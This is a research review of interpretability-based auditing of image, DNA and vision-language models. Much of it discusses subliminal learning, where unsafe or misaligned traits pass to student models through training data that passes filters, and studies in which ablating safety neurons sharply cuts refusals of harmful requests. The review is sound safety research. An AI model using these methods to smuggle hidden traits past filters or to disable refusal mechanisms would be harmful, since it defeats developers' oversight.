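Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 detectors with 18 types of built-in dependency. One detector, for example, gives a bird its full score only if the background is a beach. SAIA's descriptions got better at predicting each detector's scores on new pictures over successive rounds. Some improvement was likely by design, since SAIA keeps revising its description until the description does well on a very similar test.

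In a second, more independent measure, GPT-4 judged whether SAIA's descriptions or those of earlier methods were closer to the truth. For strong dependencies, it preferred SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. One competing method took the best of ten separate runs of a MAIA-style agent, so SAIA's advantage does not come only from having more attempts.

Ten other detectors each depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five required either one, and SAIA identified both in only one of those. A MAIA-style agent never found both. Li and colleagues think that SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute that works. An auditor looking for what triggers a dangerous behaviour could also stop at the first trigger, and removing it would leave the second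 in place.

SAIA also did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, such as a detector for glasses that favours younger wearers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the expectations of the language model that runs the agent. This is a serious weakness in a search for unknown risks, because a language model is probably also slow to propose the risks that people have not thought of.

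SAIA then examined two widely used models. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. YOLOv8, which Li and colleagues say was trained to detect objects for autonomous driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favoured cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. Li and colleagues say nobody had reported these dependencies before.

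The pedestrian result is the closest of these to a physical safety risk, since a car also has to detect people who cross elsewhere. But SAIA measured detection scores on generated pictures, and a lower score doesn't always mean a missed pedestrian. Establishing the hazard would require running the detector on real street scenes and counting the people it misses at the threshold a vehicle would use. Li and colleagues leave the judgement of harm to the model's users. SAIA, an automated agent, found this possible risk by observing YOLOv8's behaviour, without examining its activations.

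### Searching a model's neurons by text

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed procedure for analysing the neurons of an image model, with no agent to decide what to try next. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in August 2025, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute that developed SemanticLens.

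For each neuron k, SemanticLens collects the pictures x₁, …, xₙ that activate it most, usually about 30, and crops away the parts that hardly contribute. A model such as CLIP converts each cropped picture into a point in a space where pictures and text with similar meanings lie close together. The average of these points represents the neuron:

ϑₖ = (F(x₁) + … + F(xₙ)) / n

Here F is the conversion. A user can then search for a concept by typing it. If t is the point for the typed text and t₀ the point for an empty text, the neuron's score is

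cos(t, ϑₖ) − cos(t₀, ϑₖ)

where cos measures how closely two points agree in direction. A positive score means that the neuron's pictures match the concept better than they match no concept at all. An auditor can list valid concepts for a class and also spurious ones, and see which neurons match either list. Neurons that match neither need a closer look.

SemanticLens also estimates how much each neuron contributed to a given prediction, by tracing the prediction back through the network.

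Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and examined the class "ox". Valid concepts such as curved horns were important, but so were some neurons that matched nothing on the list. The pictures that activated those neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. The association came from the training photographs, many of which showed farmers ploughing with oxen, palm trees in the background or watermarks.

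They then generated pictures that contained these cues but no ox. When the pictures had only one cue (a person, a palm tree or a cart), the classifier's "ox" score still distinguished them from pictures of real oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, which means that a picture without an ox scored higher than a picture of a real ox in about one of every eleven pairs. "Ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures with all three cues.

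Analysis of the neurons revealed the cues before tests on new pictures confirmed that the cues affected the output. This meets the standard for discovery by internal analysis, although a person had to inspect the neurons that the automatic labels missed. The danger is modest, because mistakes in recognising an ox would do little harm.

The same search found a neuron that responded to people with dark skin. The model used this neuron to recognise steel drums, which Dreyer and colleagues say may point to a fairness problem. They also audited 26 other classes and found that spurious or background features contributed to every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This does not by itself show 26 practical failures, because a cue can contribute without changing many answers. In the ox tests, for example, no single cue had much effect.

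SemanticLens also depends on the model it uses to represent the meaning of pictures. SAIA found that one version of CLIP associates teachers with classrooms. If the version that SemanticLens uses has a similar association, a neuron that responds to blackboards might match the word "teacher", and the audit would repeat CLIP's mistake. The method also works less well on models whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues found this problem in VGG-16, an older image classifier, and suggest that SemanticLens could be applied to sparse autoencoder features instead.

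Spurious cues become a direct safety risk in medicine, where a model may rely on a mark on the image instead of the disease. Dreyer and colleagues also used SemanticLens to find and correct faults in a melanoma detector, comparing its concepts with the ABCDE rule, a common guide to the visual signs of melanoma. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to detect spurious behaviour in medical models and trace it to the training data. They worked with four medical datasets, some with artefacts the researchers controlled and some with artefacts already in the data. The second kind is closer to what a hospital would face.

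### Two neurons and a swapped colour channel

People used a model's internals to track down a fault before agents could. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) is a tool that shows people how a model combines several modalities. It displays how much each modality contributes, how parts of different modalities interact, what the features near the output respond to, and how the model combines those features into an answer.

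The measure of interaction comes from calculus. Let f be the model's score for an answer, x₁ a word in the question and x₂ a part of the picture. If the model treats them separately, then

f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂)

and the second derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero, because each term depends on only one of the inputs. If f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂, the derivative is 4, so the effect of the word depends on the picture. MultiViz calculates this for one word and every part of the picture, then highlights the parts with the largest values. For the word "birds", it highlighted the birds. The same measure might show whether a vision-language model takes a photograph into account when it reads a harmless question, but Liang and colleagues used it for ordinary tasks.

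In a debugging study, three people examined LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures. They looked at the five neurons in its second-to-last layer that were most active when it gave wrong answers. Two of the five consistently responded to questions about colour, and the errors were worst for blue. When blue was the right answer or the model's answer, the model was correct only 5.5% of the time, and these mistakes made up 8.8% of all its errors.

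The researchers then read the source code and found that widely used software for preparing the pictures had swapped the red and blue channels. Computers usually store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, so orange is roughly (255, 165, 0). Swapping red and blue turns it into (0, 165, 255), a bright blue. This fits the model's mistakes, which included calling blue things "orange" and orange things "blue".

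The researchers started from observed errors, choosing neurons that were active on wrong answers. Someone who sorted the wrong answers by colour might have noticed the same pattern. The neurons narrowed the search to colour, but Liang and colleagues also concluded from the tool that the model perceived the pictures correctly and failed at the final prediction. In fact, the bug had altered the pictures before the model's image encoder processed them. An auditor who trusted that diagnosis might have retrained the last layers and left the bug in place.

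### Sound and robot control

Liang and colleagues also tested MultiViz on a model that judges people's sentiment and emotions from their words, video and voice. They asked participants to predict the model's answers from MultiViz's visualisations. Participants who saw only how much each modality contributed were right 71.7% of the time. Those who also saw what the model's main features responded to, with similar examples, were right every time. The study provides little evidence about how the model processes sound, because it had only three people in each condition and 20 examples, and sound was one of three inputs. It aimed to help people understand the model and found no safety risk.

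The experiments that introduced MAIA, SAIA and SemanticLens analysed image models, and Mechanist's case studies covered text, images and DNA. None of this work therefore shows automated analysis finding a safety risk in a model of sound or robot control.

MAIA's method could probably work for sound if the agent had a tool that changed one property of a recording and left the rest alone. Testing whether a speech model treats accents differently, for instance, would require changing the accent but keeping the words, the speaker's apparent age and the background noise. MAIA's trouble with bow ties suggests that the results would depend heavily on the quality of this tool.

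Robot control would require a bigger change. SAIA's pedestrian finding comes closest, but YOLOv8 only detects objects in pictures and does not control a vehicle's movement. SAIA also needs a single score for each picture, whereas a control model produces a series of movements, each of which changes what the robot's camera records next. An agent would have to run whole episodes in a simulator and take a measurement such as the robot's distance from a person. A feature that seems to stand for "fast" would be a safety concern only if changing it made the robot move dangerously in those episodes.

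### Steering a DNA model

The DNA experiment, in *Mechanist*, used Evo 2, a model trained on whole genomes that can generate new DNA sequences letter by letter. Evo 2 does not take instructions in words, so a biologist who wants a particular kind of protein usually has it generate many sequences and keeps the best ones. *Mechanist* instead tried to control generation to increase the protein's share of alpha helix, a coil that parts of many proteins fold into.

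From the autoencoder's labels, Mechanist chose a feature associated with alpha helices and strengthened it while Evo 2 generated DNA. Software then predicted the structure of the proteins that the DNA encodes. As a control, the system also steered with a randomly chosen feature. The comparison covered 900 generated sequences, and the table gives the average predicted helix content:

| Sequences included | No steering | Random feature | Helix feature |
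|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.8% | 43.2% | 56.6% |
| Confidence score of at least 0.4 | 45.4% | 45.2% | 58.7% |
| Confidence score of at least 0.5 | 45.6% | 45.8% | 56.9% |

The random feature made almost no difference, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the increase. The confidence score, pLDDT, is the prediction software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how reliable its structure is. The effect remained after Mechanist removed the least reliable structures, although both cut-offs are lenient by the usual convention, which treats a score below 0.7 as low confidence.

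Up to a steering strength of 8, predicted helix content rose while the share of sequences with a valid open reading frame (a stretch of DNA that a cell could read as a protein) stayed largely the same. Beyond 8, helix content continued to rise, but far fewer sequences had a valid reading frame, so Mechanist chose 8. Measuring only helix content would have favoured a setting that damaged the model's ability to generate usable DNA. The gain at strength 8, 12.8 percentage points, is the same as the gain in the main result. Mechanist may therefore have chosen the setting on the same sequences that it used to report the effect, which could exaggerate the effect somewhat.

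In one example, steering increased the predicted helix content from 39.1% to 59.1%, with a confidence score of 0.79. These figures come from software, not from measurements of a real protein. The experiment compared steering with unsteered generation, but not with generating many sequences and keeping the best, so it doesn't show whether steering would give a biologist better results than that method for the same amount of computation.

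The experiment is good evidence that an agent can find a feature in a DNA model and use it to control a property of the output, but it did not discover a safety risk. A person had specified the property in advance, alpha helices are common and harmless, and Mechanist was not looking for a dangerous tendency in Evo 2. The same method might work for a harmful property if the model had learned a feature for it and the feature's label was accurate. An auditor would then need to show that steering produced sequences with the harmful property, and a software prediction would be weak evidence for that.

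## Has an AI system found a risk that passes from text to images?

Unlike the DNA experiment, Mechanist's laboratory experiment led to a claim about safety. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training data that does not visibly contain the trait. Mechanist's developers say their experiment reveals a risk that nobody had recognised, because the student gave unsafe answers to questions with pictures even though its training text looked entirely safe.

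### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the model on those sequences. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more often than before, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

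The student can pick up more than a single word. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a teacher told to be obsessed with cats, whose student might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model with public weights.

This matters for safety because developers often train one model on another's output and rely on filters to remove harmful examples. Filtering the text can't remove a trait that isn't visible in it. Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up misaligned behaviour in the same way as harmless preferences.

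### Why teacher and student must share a starting model

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original work, a student built on a different base model does not learn the trait. The usual explanation is that a neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so changing them to make a model prefer owls also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to write those numbers will tend to change in the same direction, which moves it towards preferring owls too.

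For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, that both start at 0. It writes the number a + b, and its fondness for owls is b. Fine-tuning has raised the teacher's b to 1, so the teacher writes 1 instead of the original model's 0. The student starts with a = b = 0 and trains only to write 1. Both parameters affect the number equally, so ordinary training raises each to 0.5. The student now writes 1, and its fondness for owls has also risen to 0.5. If a student with a different design wrote a + c instead, the same training would change a and c but leave b, and therefore its fondness for owls, at 0.

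Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give the general form. Let the teacher's parameters be θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point, Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher moved. If training changes the student's parameters by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

When δ · Δ is positive and δ is small enough, the change in squared distance is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. In the example, δ = (0.5, 0.5), Δ = (0, 1) and ε = 1. The change is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.5.

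There is also a reason to expect δ · Δ to be positive. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJΔ. One small training step towards those outputs, with step size η, gives δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, so

δ · Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's fine-tuning did not affect its outputs on the training prompts. The calculation assumes a small step and a student trained on the teacher's exact output scores. Real students usually take thousands of steps on sampled text, so the effect is likely but not guaranteed. Hatami and colleagues found settings in which more training data did not strengthen it.

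Researchers have also studied how the data transmits the trait. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Amjith and colleagues, found that transfer depends mainly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Zur and colleagues found that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" can also raise its probability of writing "087".

Training a student built on a different model is a useful test, because this kind of transfer needs a shared starting model. If a trait still passes to that student, the training data probably contained visible evidence of it.

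### The laboratory experiment

The experiment in *Mechanist* began with a teacher model trained to give bad laboratory advice. Its 2,321 training examples came from LabSafety-Bench, a benchmark of laboratory safety questions. In 1,406 of them, the prompt described a situation and the target answer recommended something unsafe, such as leaving containers of radioactive isotopes open during short breaks. The other 915 were multiple-choice questions with a wrong option as the target answer.

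Mechanist then asked this teacher and a regular one 24,000 new questions about the correct, safe way to do things such as dispose of needles, handle cryogenic liquids or use a Bunsen burner. It discarded every answer that GPT-4o judged unsafe. From the remaining answers, it used 2,380 from each teacher as text-only training data for that teacher's students.

The students trained with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They then answered 133 multiple-choice questions that combined text and images. The percentages for the students are averages over three training runs:

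| Model | Unsafe answers | Approximate number out of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 20.3% | 27 |
| Student of the regular teacher | 18.3% | 24 |
| Student of the unsafe teacher | 48.6% | 65 |

One question paired a picture of a flammability warning symbol with text about how to handle the chemical. The unsafe teacher's student chose storing the chemical in a pressurised container over keeping it away from flammable materials.

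The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The sampling error on 133 questions is about four percentage points, and the two kinds of student differ by 30. The three runs may all have used text from the same unsafe teacher. If so, they show that retraining the student gives a similar result, but another unsafe teacher might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Who found the risk, and how

The evidence for this risk is a count of answers. The experiment did not use probes, ablation or any other method to analyze the student's internals, although Mechanist used ablation in its study of beliefs. The laboratory result therefore provides no evidence that automated analysis of internals can find such a risk.

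Mechanist's developers say it made the discovery autonomously. They have promised to publish the user's input for each result, which would show whether the user had already mentioned subliminal learning or laboratories.

The discovery is also only partly new, because Cloud and colleagues had already shown that unwanted behaviour can pass through harmless-looking data. Mechanist added training text that appears to teach the opposite of that behaviour, and a test with pictures.

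### Bad advice may have passed the filter

The laboratory student was trained on laboratory advice and then tested on laboratory safety, whereas the number sequences contained nothing about owls. If some of the advice was bad, the student could have learned directly from its content.

*Mechanist* gives one example of an answer that passed the filter. Asked how to manage sharps and needle disposal, the teacher advised storing used sharps in containers "until collection instructions from a healthcare provider are confirmed." The answer does not mention that the container should resist punctures, and a healthcare provider has no obvious role in a laboratory's waste collection. GPT-4o was instructed to reject advice that recommends, normalises or downplays a risky practice, so an answer that only leaves out an important precaution could easily pass.

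Even a fairly accurate filter might leave many unsafe answers, because the teacher that wrote them was trained to be unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of that teacher's 24,000 answers were unsafe and GPT-4o wrongly passed 3% of those. The filtered text would then contain 648 unsafe answers and 2,400 safe ones, so about a fifth of it would be unsafe. If only 5% of the regular teacher's answers were unsafe, the same error rate would leave 36 unsafe answers and 22,800 safe ones.

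This would still be a danger for anyone who filters training data with a language model, but the remedy would be different. A stricter filter would help much more if the student learned from visible bad advice than if the trait passed through features of the text that no reviewer would recognise as unsafe.

### A wrong answer may not be an unsafe one

The test appears to count any wrong option as unsafe. A model that had become worse at answering questions would then look more dangerous, even if it had no tendency to give unsafe advice. With four options, a random guess is wrong 75% of the time. A student that guessed on half the questions and otherwise did as well as the untuned model would be wrong 47.7% of the time, close to the 48.6% that Mechanist found.

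One possible cause is the length of the training answers. The published examples of the unsafe teacher's training targets are single sentences, and so is its advice about sharps. The regular teacher was the base model without fine-tuning and may well have written longer, more careful answers. A student that learned to answer in one sentence might choose an option without first working through the question, and that alone could lower its accuracy.

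Comparing the two students can't rule this out, because their teachers differed in more than safety. Only one had been fine-tuned on 2,321 short answers. A better control would be a teacher fine-tuned on the same questions with safe answers of similar length.

The appendix to *Mechanist* describes text-only tests that might have helped explain the unsafe answers, but gives no results for them. Normal scores on unrelated questions would have made a general loss of ability unlikely. A high rate of wrong answers on text-only laboratory questions would have shown that the problem did not depend on pictures. Without these results, the unsafe answers could come from a hidden trait, visible bad advice, lost accuracy or some combination.

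### Inconsistencies in the published account

The main text of the latest version lists the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that the student started from, but the appendix lists it as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This may be a simple error. If the appendix is right, however, the teacher and student did not share a starting model, so the usual explanation of subliminal learning would not apply, and visible bad advice would be a much more likely cause.

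The appendix also gives two conflicting descriptions of the student's training data. The first matches the account above, with 2,380 examples from questions written independently of LabSafety-Bench. The second gives 2,321 examples with questions from LabSafety-Bench itself. It may be left over from an earlier draft, since it also describes the data as the teacher's. If it is accurate, the student trained on questions from the benchmark used to test it, which would make ordinary learning from the content more likely.

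According to the main text, the appendix also reports the laboratory risk for another model, Gemma3-4B-it, but those results do not appear to be there. They would be valuable because a similar increase in a second family of models would make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to Qwen3.5-9B. Until Mechanist's developers correct these details, other researchers can't be sure which experiment to repeat.

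### Bananas and apples

A second experiment used Qwen-Image, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The teacher was a version of the model that tended to generate bananas. Mechanist had the teacher generate pictures of fruit and removed those that a language model classified as bananas. It then trained students on the remaining pictures and their prompts, using 164 pairs for each student. Apples were the main fruit in about half of the pictures.

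On 160 prompts such as "your favorite fruit", students of the banana-preferring teacher generated bananas 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the untuned model and 2.1% for students of a regular teacher.

This experiment does not show anything passing between modalities, because the students were both trained and tested on generating pictures from text. It does avoid one weakness of the laboratory experiment, since merely becoming worse at drawing would not make a student especially likely to draw bananas.

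The filter remains a problem because it asked which fruit was the main object in each picture, so a picture with an apple in front and bananas behind it could pass. One of the training prompts asked for a fruit in a market stall, where bananas would be natural in the background. There were only 164 pictures, so a person could check them all. The published account also identifies the filter inconsistently, as GPT-5.4 in the main text and GPT-4o in the appendix.

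### What human-led studies have found

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the laboratory experiment or a reply to it. Two research groups have studied subliminal learning in multimodal models with other methods, and neither cites *Mechanist*.

Amjith and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a trait can pass from text to images. Their teachers and students were all copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Each teacher was told to love one of 35 things, such as cats, the colour teal or stained glass. Its student trained on 100,000 number sequences, which contained no bad advice or background banana that a filter could have missed.

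The researchers measured whether the student's activations for unrelated pictures, such as clouds, had moved towards those for pictures of the trait. If r is the average activation for the unrelated pictures before training and s is the average after it, the shift is

(s − r) · d / ‖d‖²

For a cat student, d is the difference between the original model's average activations for pictures of cats and for pictures of other animals. A shift of 1 would mean that the unrelated pictures had moved that whole distance towards cats. The average shift for animals and colours was 0.054, or 5.4% of the distance. This was small, but across all the traits, 53 of 56 students shifted in the expected direction.

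Training on numbers changed the activations for pictures because the same language model processes both. The researchers left the image encoder unchanged. Much of the shift came from a nearly constant vector that training had, in effect, added at every token. When the researchers added that vector to the original model, its activations for pictures moved further towards the trait than the student's had.

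They then used the students to interpret prompts for an otherwise unchanged image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.6). With an owl student, "A creature of the night." produced owls 7.9 points more often. Preferences for colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures. The constant vector affects the whole prompt slightly, which can change the choice of animal, but the colour of a dress depends mostly on the activation for the word "dress".

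However, a preference for cats is very different from a tendency to give dangerous advice, and the students mostly picked up the topic without the teacher's attitude to it. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more cats than the original model, by 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and 15.1 points on prompts about a hated one. In the laboratory experiment, both students trained on the same topic. If the topic alone had passed to them, they should have done about equally well on the test.

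Teachers' attitudes did sometimes pass to their students' written answers. Students whose teacher loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, against 3% for students whose teacher hated it. For cats, the rates were almost the same (42% and 39%). Mechanist's students also answered in text, so they could have picked up an unsafe attitude.

Hatami and colleagues used a better control than Mechanist did. They fine-tuned one teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal, and trained another on the same pairs of pictures, where that animal was the right answer only half the time. Both teachers then counted shapes in simple images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. They kept an image only if both teachers had followed the rules, so the students' training data differed only in the numbers.

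The largest effect was for pandas in a model with about 3 billion parameters, where the student of the panda-preferring teacher chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control. Effects were usually smaller for other animals, and preferences for features of faces, such as beards or hats, transferred weakly. These students trained on images as well as numbers, so the study shows that subliminal learning occurs in vision-language models but not that a trait can pass from text alone to images.

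When explaining its choices, the panda student also used more of its teacher's wording than the control did, even when all three models had chosen the same picture and the researchers had removed the animals' names. A student can therefore pick up habits that have little to do with the preference under study, which makes it more plausible that Mechanist's student picked up some other habit from its teacher that lowered its score.

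Mechanist's effect is also much larger than these. The difference was 30 points after training on 2,380 texts, while Hatami and colleagues found at most about 10 points after training on 8,000 examples. The traits and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the larger effect would be easier to explain if the laboratory advice contained visible clues as well as hidden ones.

### Reading the trait from the weights

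Amjith and colleagues did something that Mechanist did not do in its laboratory experiment: they looked for the trait inside the student. Their method, the weight lens, examines how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. For a candidate word w, let τ be the direction that represents it in the original model, scaled to length 1, and let ΔW be the change to one of the weight matrices that write to the model's activations. The word's score is

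s(w) = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖²

with the sum over all such matrices. A high score means that fine-tuning had a large effect along the word's direction. The method doesn't need the training data or any answers from the student.

The researchers tried the lens on 30 students with preferences for animals or colours. Among 12,688 English words, it ranked the right one first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. For students that preferred cats, the top word was "kitten". On a shorter list of 30 answers, the lens ranked the trait first for 25 students. Ranking the same answers by how likely the student was to give each one when asked for its favourite put the trait first for at most 17. The lens could also distinguish students with a trait from students of neutral teachers almost perfectly.

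This comes much closer to finding a hidden trait by internal analysis than the laboratory experiment, although people designed the method and had planted the traits. It might not work as well for unsafe advice, because no single word describes that tendency. The top word might be "laboratory" for both Mechanist's student and the regular teacher's student. However, Amjith and colleagues report that the lens reflects whether a teacher loved or hated something, so it would be worth comparing the two laboratory students with phrases such as "careful advice" and "dangerous advice".

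### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A few more experiments could show why the laboratory student gave so many wrong answers. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts if it is the main cause, assuming that teacher and student did start from the same model:

| Experiment | Hidden trait | Visible bad advice | Lost accuracy from short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a student built on a different model on the same 2,380 texts | Few extra wrong answers | Many extra wrong answers | Many extra wrong answers |
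| Have specialists remove any bad advice from the texts, then retrain | Little change | Fewer wrong answers | Little change |
| Compare with a teacher fine-tuned on safe answers of the same length | Difference remains | Difference remains | Difference mostly disappears |
| Test the student on picture questions about other subjects | Mostly normal accuracy | Mostly normal accuracy | Lower accuracy |

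The researchers could also train a student on number sequences written by the unsafe teacher. If that student also gave more unsafe answers, visible bad advice could not be the reason. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because numbers may transmit this trait less well than sentences do.

Sorting the wrong options by how dangerous they are would also help and needs no new training. A student that guesses should choose harmless wrong options about as often as dangerous ones, while one with an unsafe tendency should choose the dangerous ones more often. The researchers could also ask the student which option is the most hazardous. If it answers correctly but still recommends that option, it retains the knowledge but does not use it to give safe advice.

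To test what the pictures contribute, they could replace each one with a written description, such as "a flammability warning symbol", and ask the same question. If the student is wrong about equally often, the tendency is general and also appears in questions with pictures. If it is wrong much more often with the picture, and the regular teacher's student is not, the way it handles images has changed. Comparing its activations for the two versions would then be a good way to look for the cause.

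## Do text and images reach the same safety mechanisms, and what follows for hidden risks?

Any general tendency the laboratory student learned from text could affect its answers about pictures only because the model uses some of the same components for both. Vision-language models share much of their computation between text and pictures, but it is less clear whether the shared part includes whatever makes a model refuse a dangerous request. Researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they ran different tests.

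### How a picture enters a language model

Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, describe the three parts of a typical vision-language model. An image encoder V turns a picture I into lists of numbers, a projector W converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. The picture therefore reaches the language model as

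x_img = W(V(I))

and the probability of an answer y with N tokens is

π(y | x_img, x_txt) = π(y₁ | x_img, x_txt) × … × π(y_N | x_img, x_txt, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

where x_txt is the written part of the request. After the projector, the same layers process both.

Developers often start with a language model that already refuses harmful written requests, attach an image encoder, and train the combined model to answer questions about pictures. To answer them, the model only needs to connect a picture of a gun, for example, with what it knows about guns. The training doesn't require the picture to trigger a refusal as readily as the word does. Azfar and Khan (2026) note in *SPARK* that the model may also lose some of the safety it started with.

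Refusing also takes more than one step. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Text and images might share the step that recognises harm but not the step that leads to refusal.

### Neurons and features that respond to both

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that responded both to pictures of a thing and to pictures of its written name. This shows that an image model can connect a thing with its name when both appear in pictures, but it doesn't show that typed text and pictures reach the same mechanisms inside a model.

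In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same concept in text and in images. Some of these features related to security. But such a feature shows only that the model represents the concept in both text and images. The model might still refuse a request in one form and answer it in the other.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, used such directions to make answers safer. For each of about 15,000 concepts, they found photographs that matched the concept in both picture and caption, and subtracted the average activation on poor matches from the average on good ones. They used these directions to train and label a sparse autoencoder, then weakened its undesirable features and strengthened its desirable ones. On a benchmark of harmful requests with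 pictures, the safety score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.65 to 0.98. Its score on college-level questions fell from 0.546 to 0.521.

The directions affect how the model answers requests that combine text and pictures. But every example had both a picture and a caption, so directions that tracked only the caption could have produced the same result.

### Neurons that respond to danger in either place

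In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Gemma-3-4B for neurons that matter for safety across both modalities and several languages. Every input combined a picture with text. The danger was mainly in the picture in one set and mainly in the text in another, and a third set was harmless.

For each neuron j in a layer, they calculated

ψⱼ = αⱼ‖dⱼ‖ / Σ αₖ‖dₖ‖

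where α is a neuron's average activation strength, d is the vector through which it affects later computation, and the sum covers all neurons in the layer. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and has a large outgoing vector. The researchers took the top 10% for each set, removed neurons that also ranked highly on harmless inputs, and kept those that appeared for both kinds of danger. They repeated this in six languages and kept the neurons that English shared with at least one other language.

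They then ablated different groups of neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Neurons ablated | Unsafe answers, danger mainly in picture | Unsafe answers, danger mainly in text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Random neurons in the same layers | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| Shared across both kinds of danger, but not across languages | 34.8% | 26.4% |
| Shared across both kinds of danger and across languages | 50.4% | 51.0% |

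Ablating the last group changed accuracy on college-level questions about images by only 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that some neurons help the model avoid unsafe answers wherever in the input the danger appears.

These neurons make up about 0.03% of the model's parameters. Training only them on English safety examples reduced unsafe answers, averaged over ten languages, to 10.0% when the danger was in the picture and 6.9% when it was in the text. Training the same number of random neurons achieved more than half of that improvement, so the choice of neurons helped, but much of the benefit came from the training examples.

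The training examples contained pictures as well as text, so the experiment doesn't show that text-only safety training would protect against dangerous pictures. It also doesn't show how much of the safety mechanism is shared, because Shi and colleagues selected neurons that responded to both kinds of danger and did not ablate those that responded to only one.

### Ablating the neurons behind written refusals

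*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched for the two groups separately in ten models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. The text search used written requests without pictures. The image search paired every picture with the same neutral sentence, which asked for the steps of the activity shown, so any danger had to come from the picture.

They first trained probes to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. The probes narrowed about a million neurons to around 2,000 candidates per model. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on safe requests and measured whether the model became less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. They kept a candidate only if the change was clearly larger than for a set of 300 control neurons.

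Other neurons can take over when one stops contributing, so the researchers ablated the neurons they had found and searched again, for up to three rounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in successive rounds, so a single search would have missed more than a quarter of the total.

The search found 48 to 130 text neurons in each of the ten models, but at most nine picture neurons. Ablating the picture neurons reduced refusals by up to 40 percentage points on pictures like those used to find them. On pictures from other sources, ablation had only a small effect and sometimes slightly increased refusals. These neurons may have responded to peculiarities of the first set of pictures, most of which came from one dataset.

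Ablating the text neurons also affected how models responded to pictures. The table gives refusal rates before and after ablation for five of the models. The first column averages over eight conditions, ranging from no picture to a harmful picture.

| Model | Harmful written request | Harmful picture with neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% |
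| Gemma-4-31B | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% |

Across all ten models, refusals fell by an average of 43 points for harmful text and 20 points for harmful pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B kept almost none of its refusals for harmful text but more than half of those for harmful pictures. It seems to use the text neurons to refuse some pictures and something else to refuse others.

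Qwen3.5-9B seems to work differently. It still refused most written requests after the ablation, but refused about a third fewer harmful pictures. This may be because written requests activate the refusal mechanism strongly enough to trigger refusal even when it is partly damaged, while pictures activate it more weakly.

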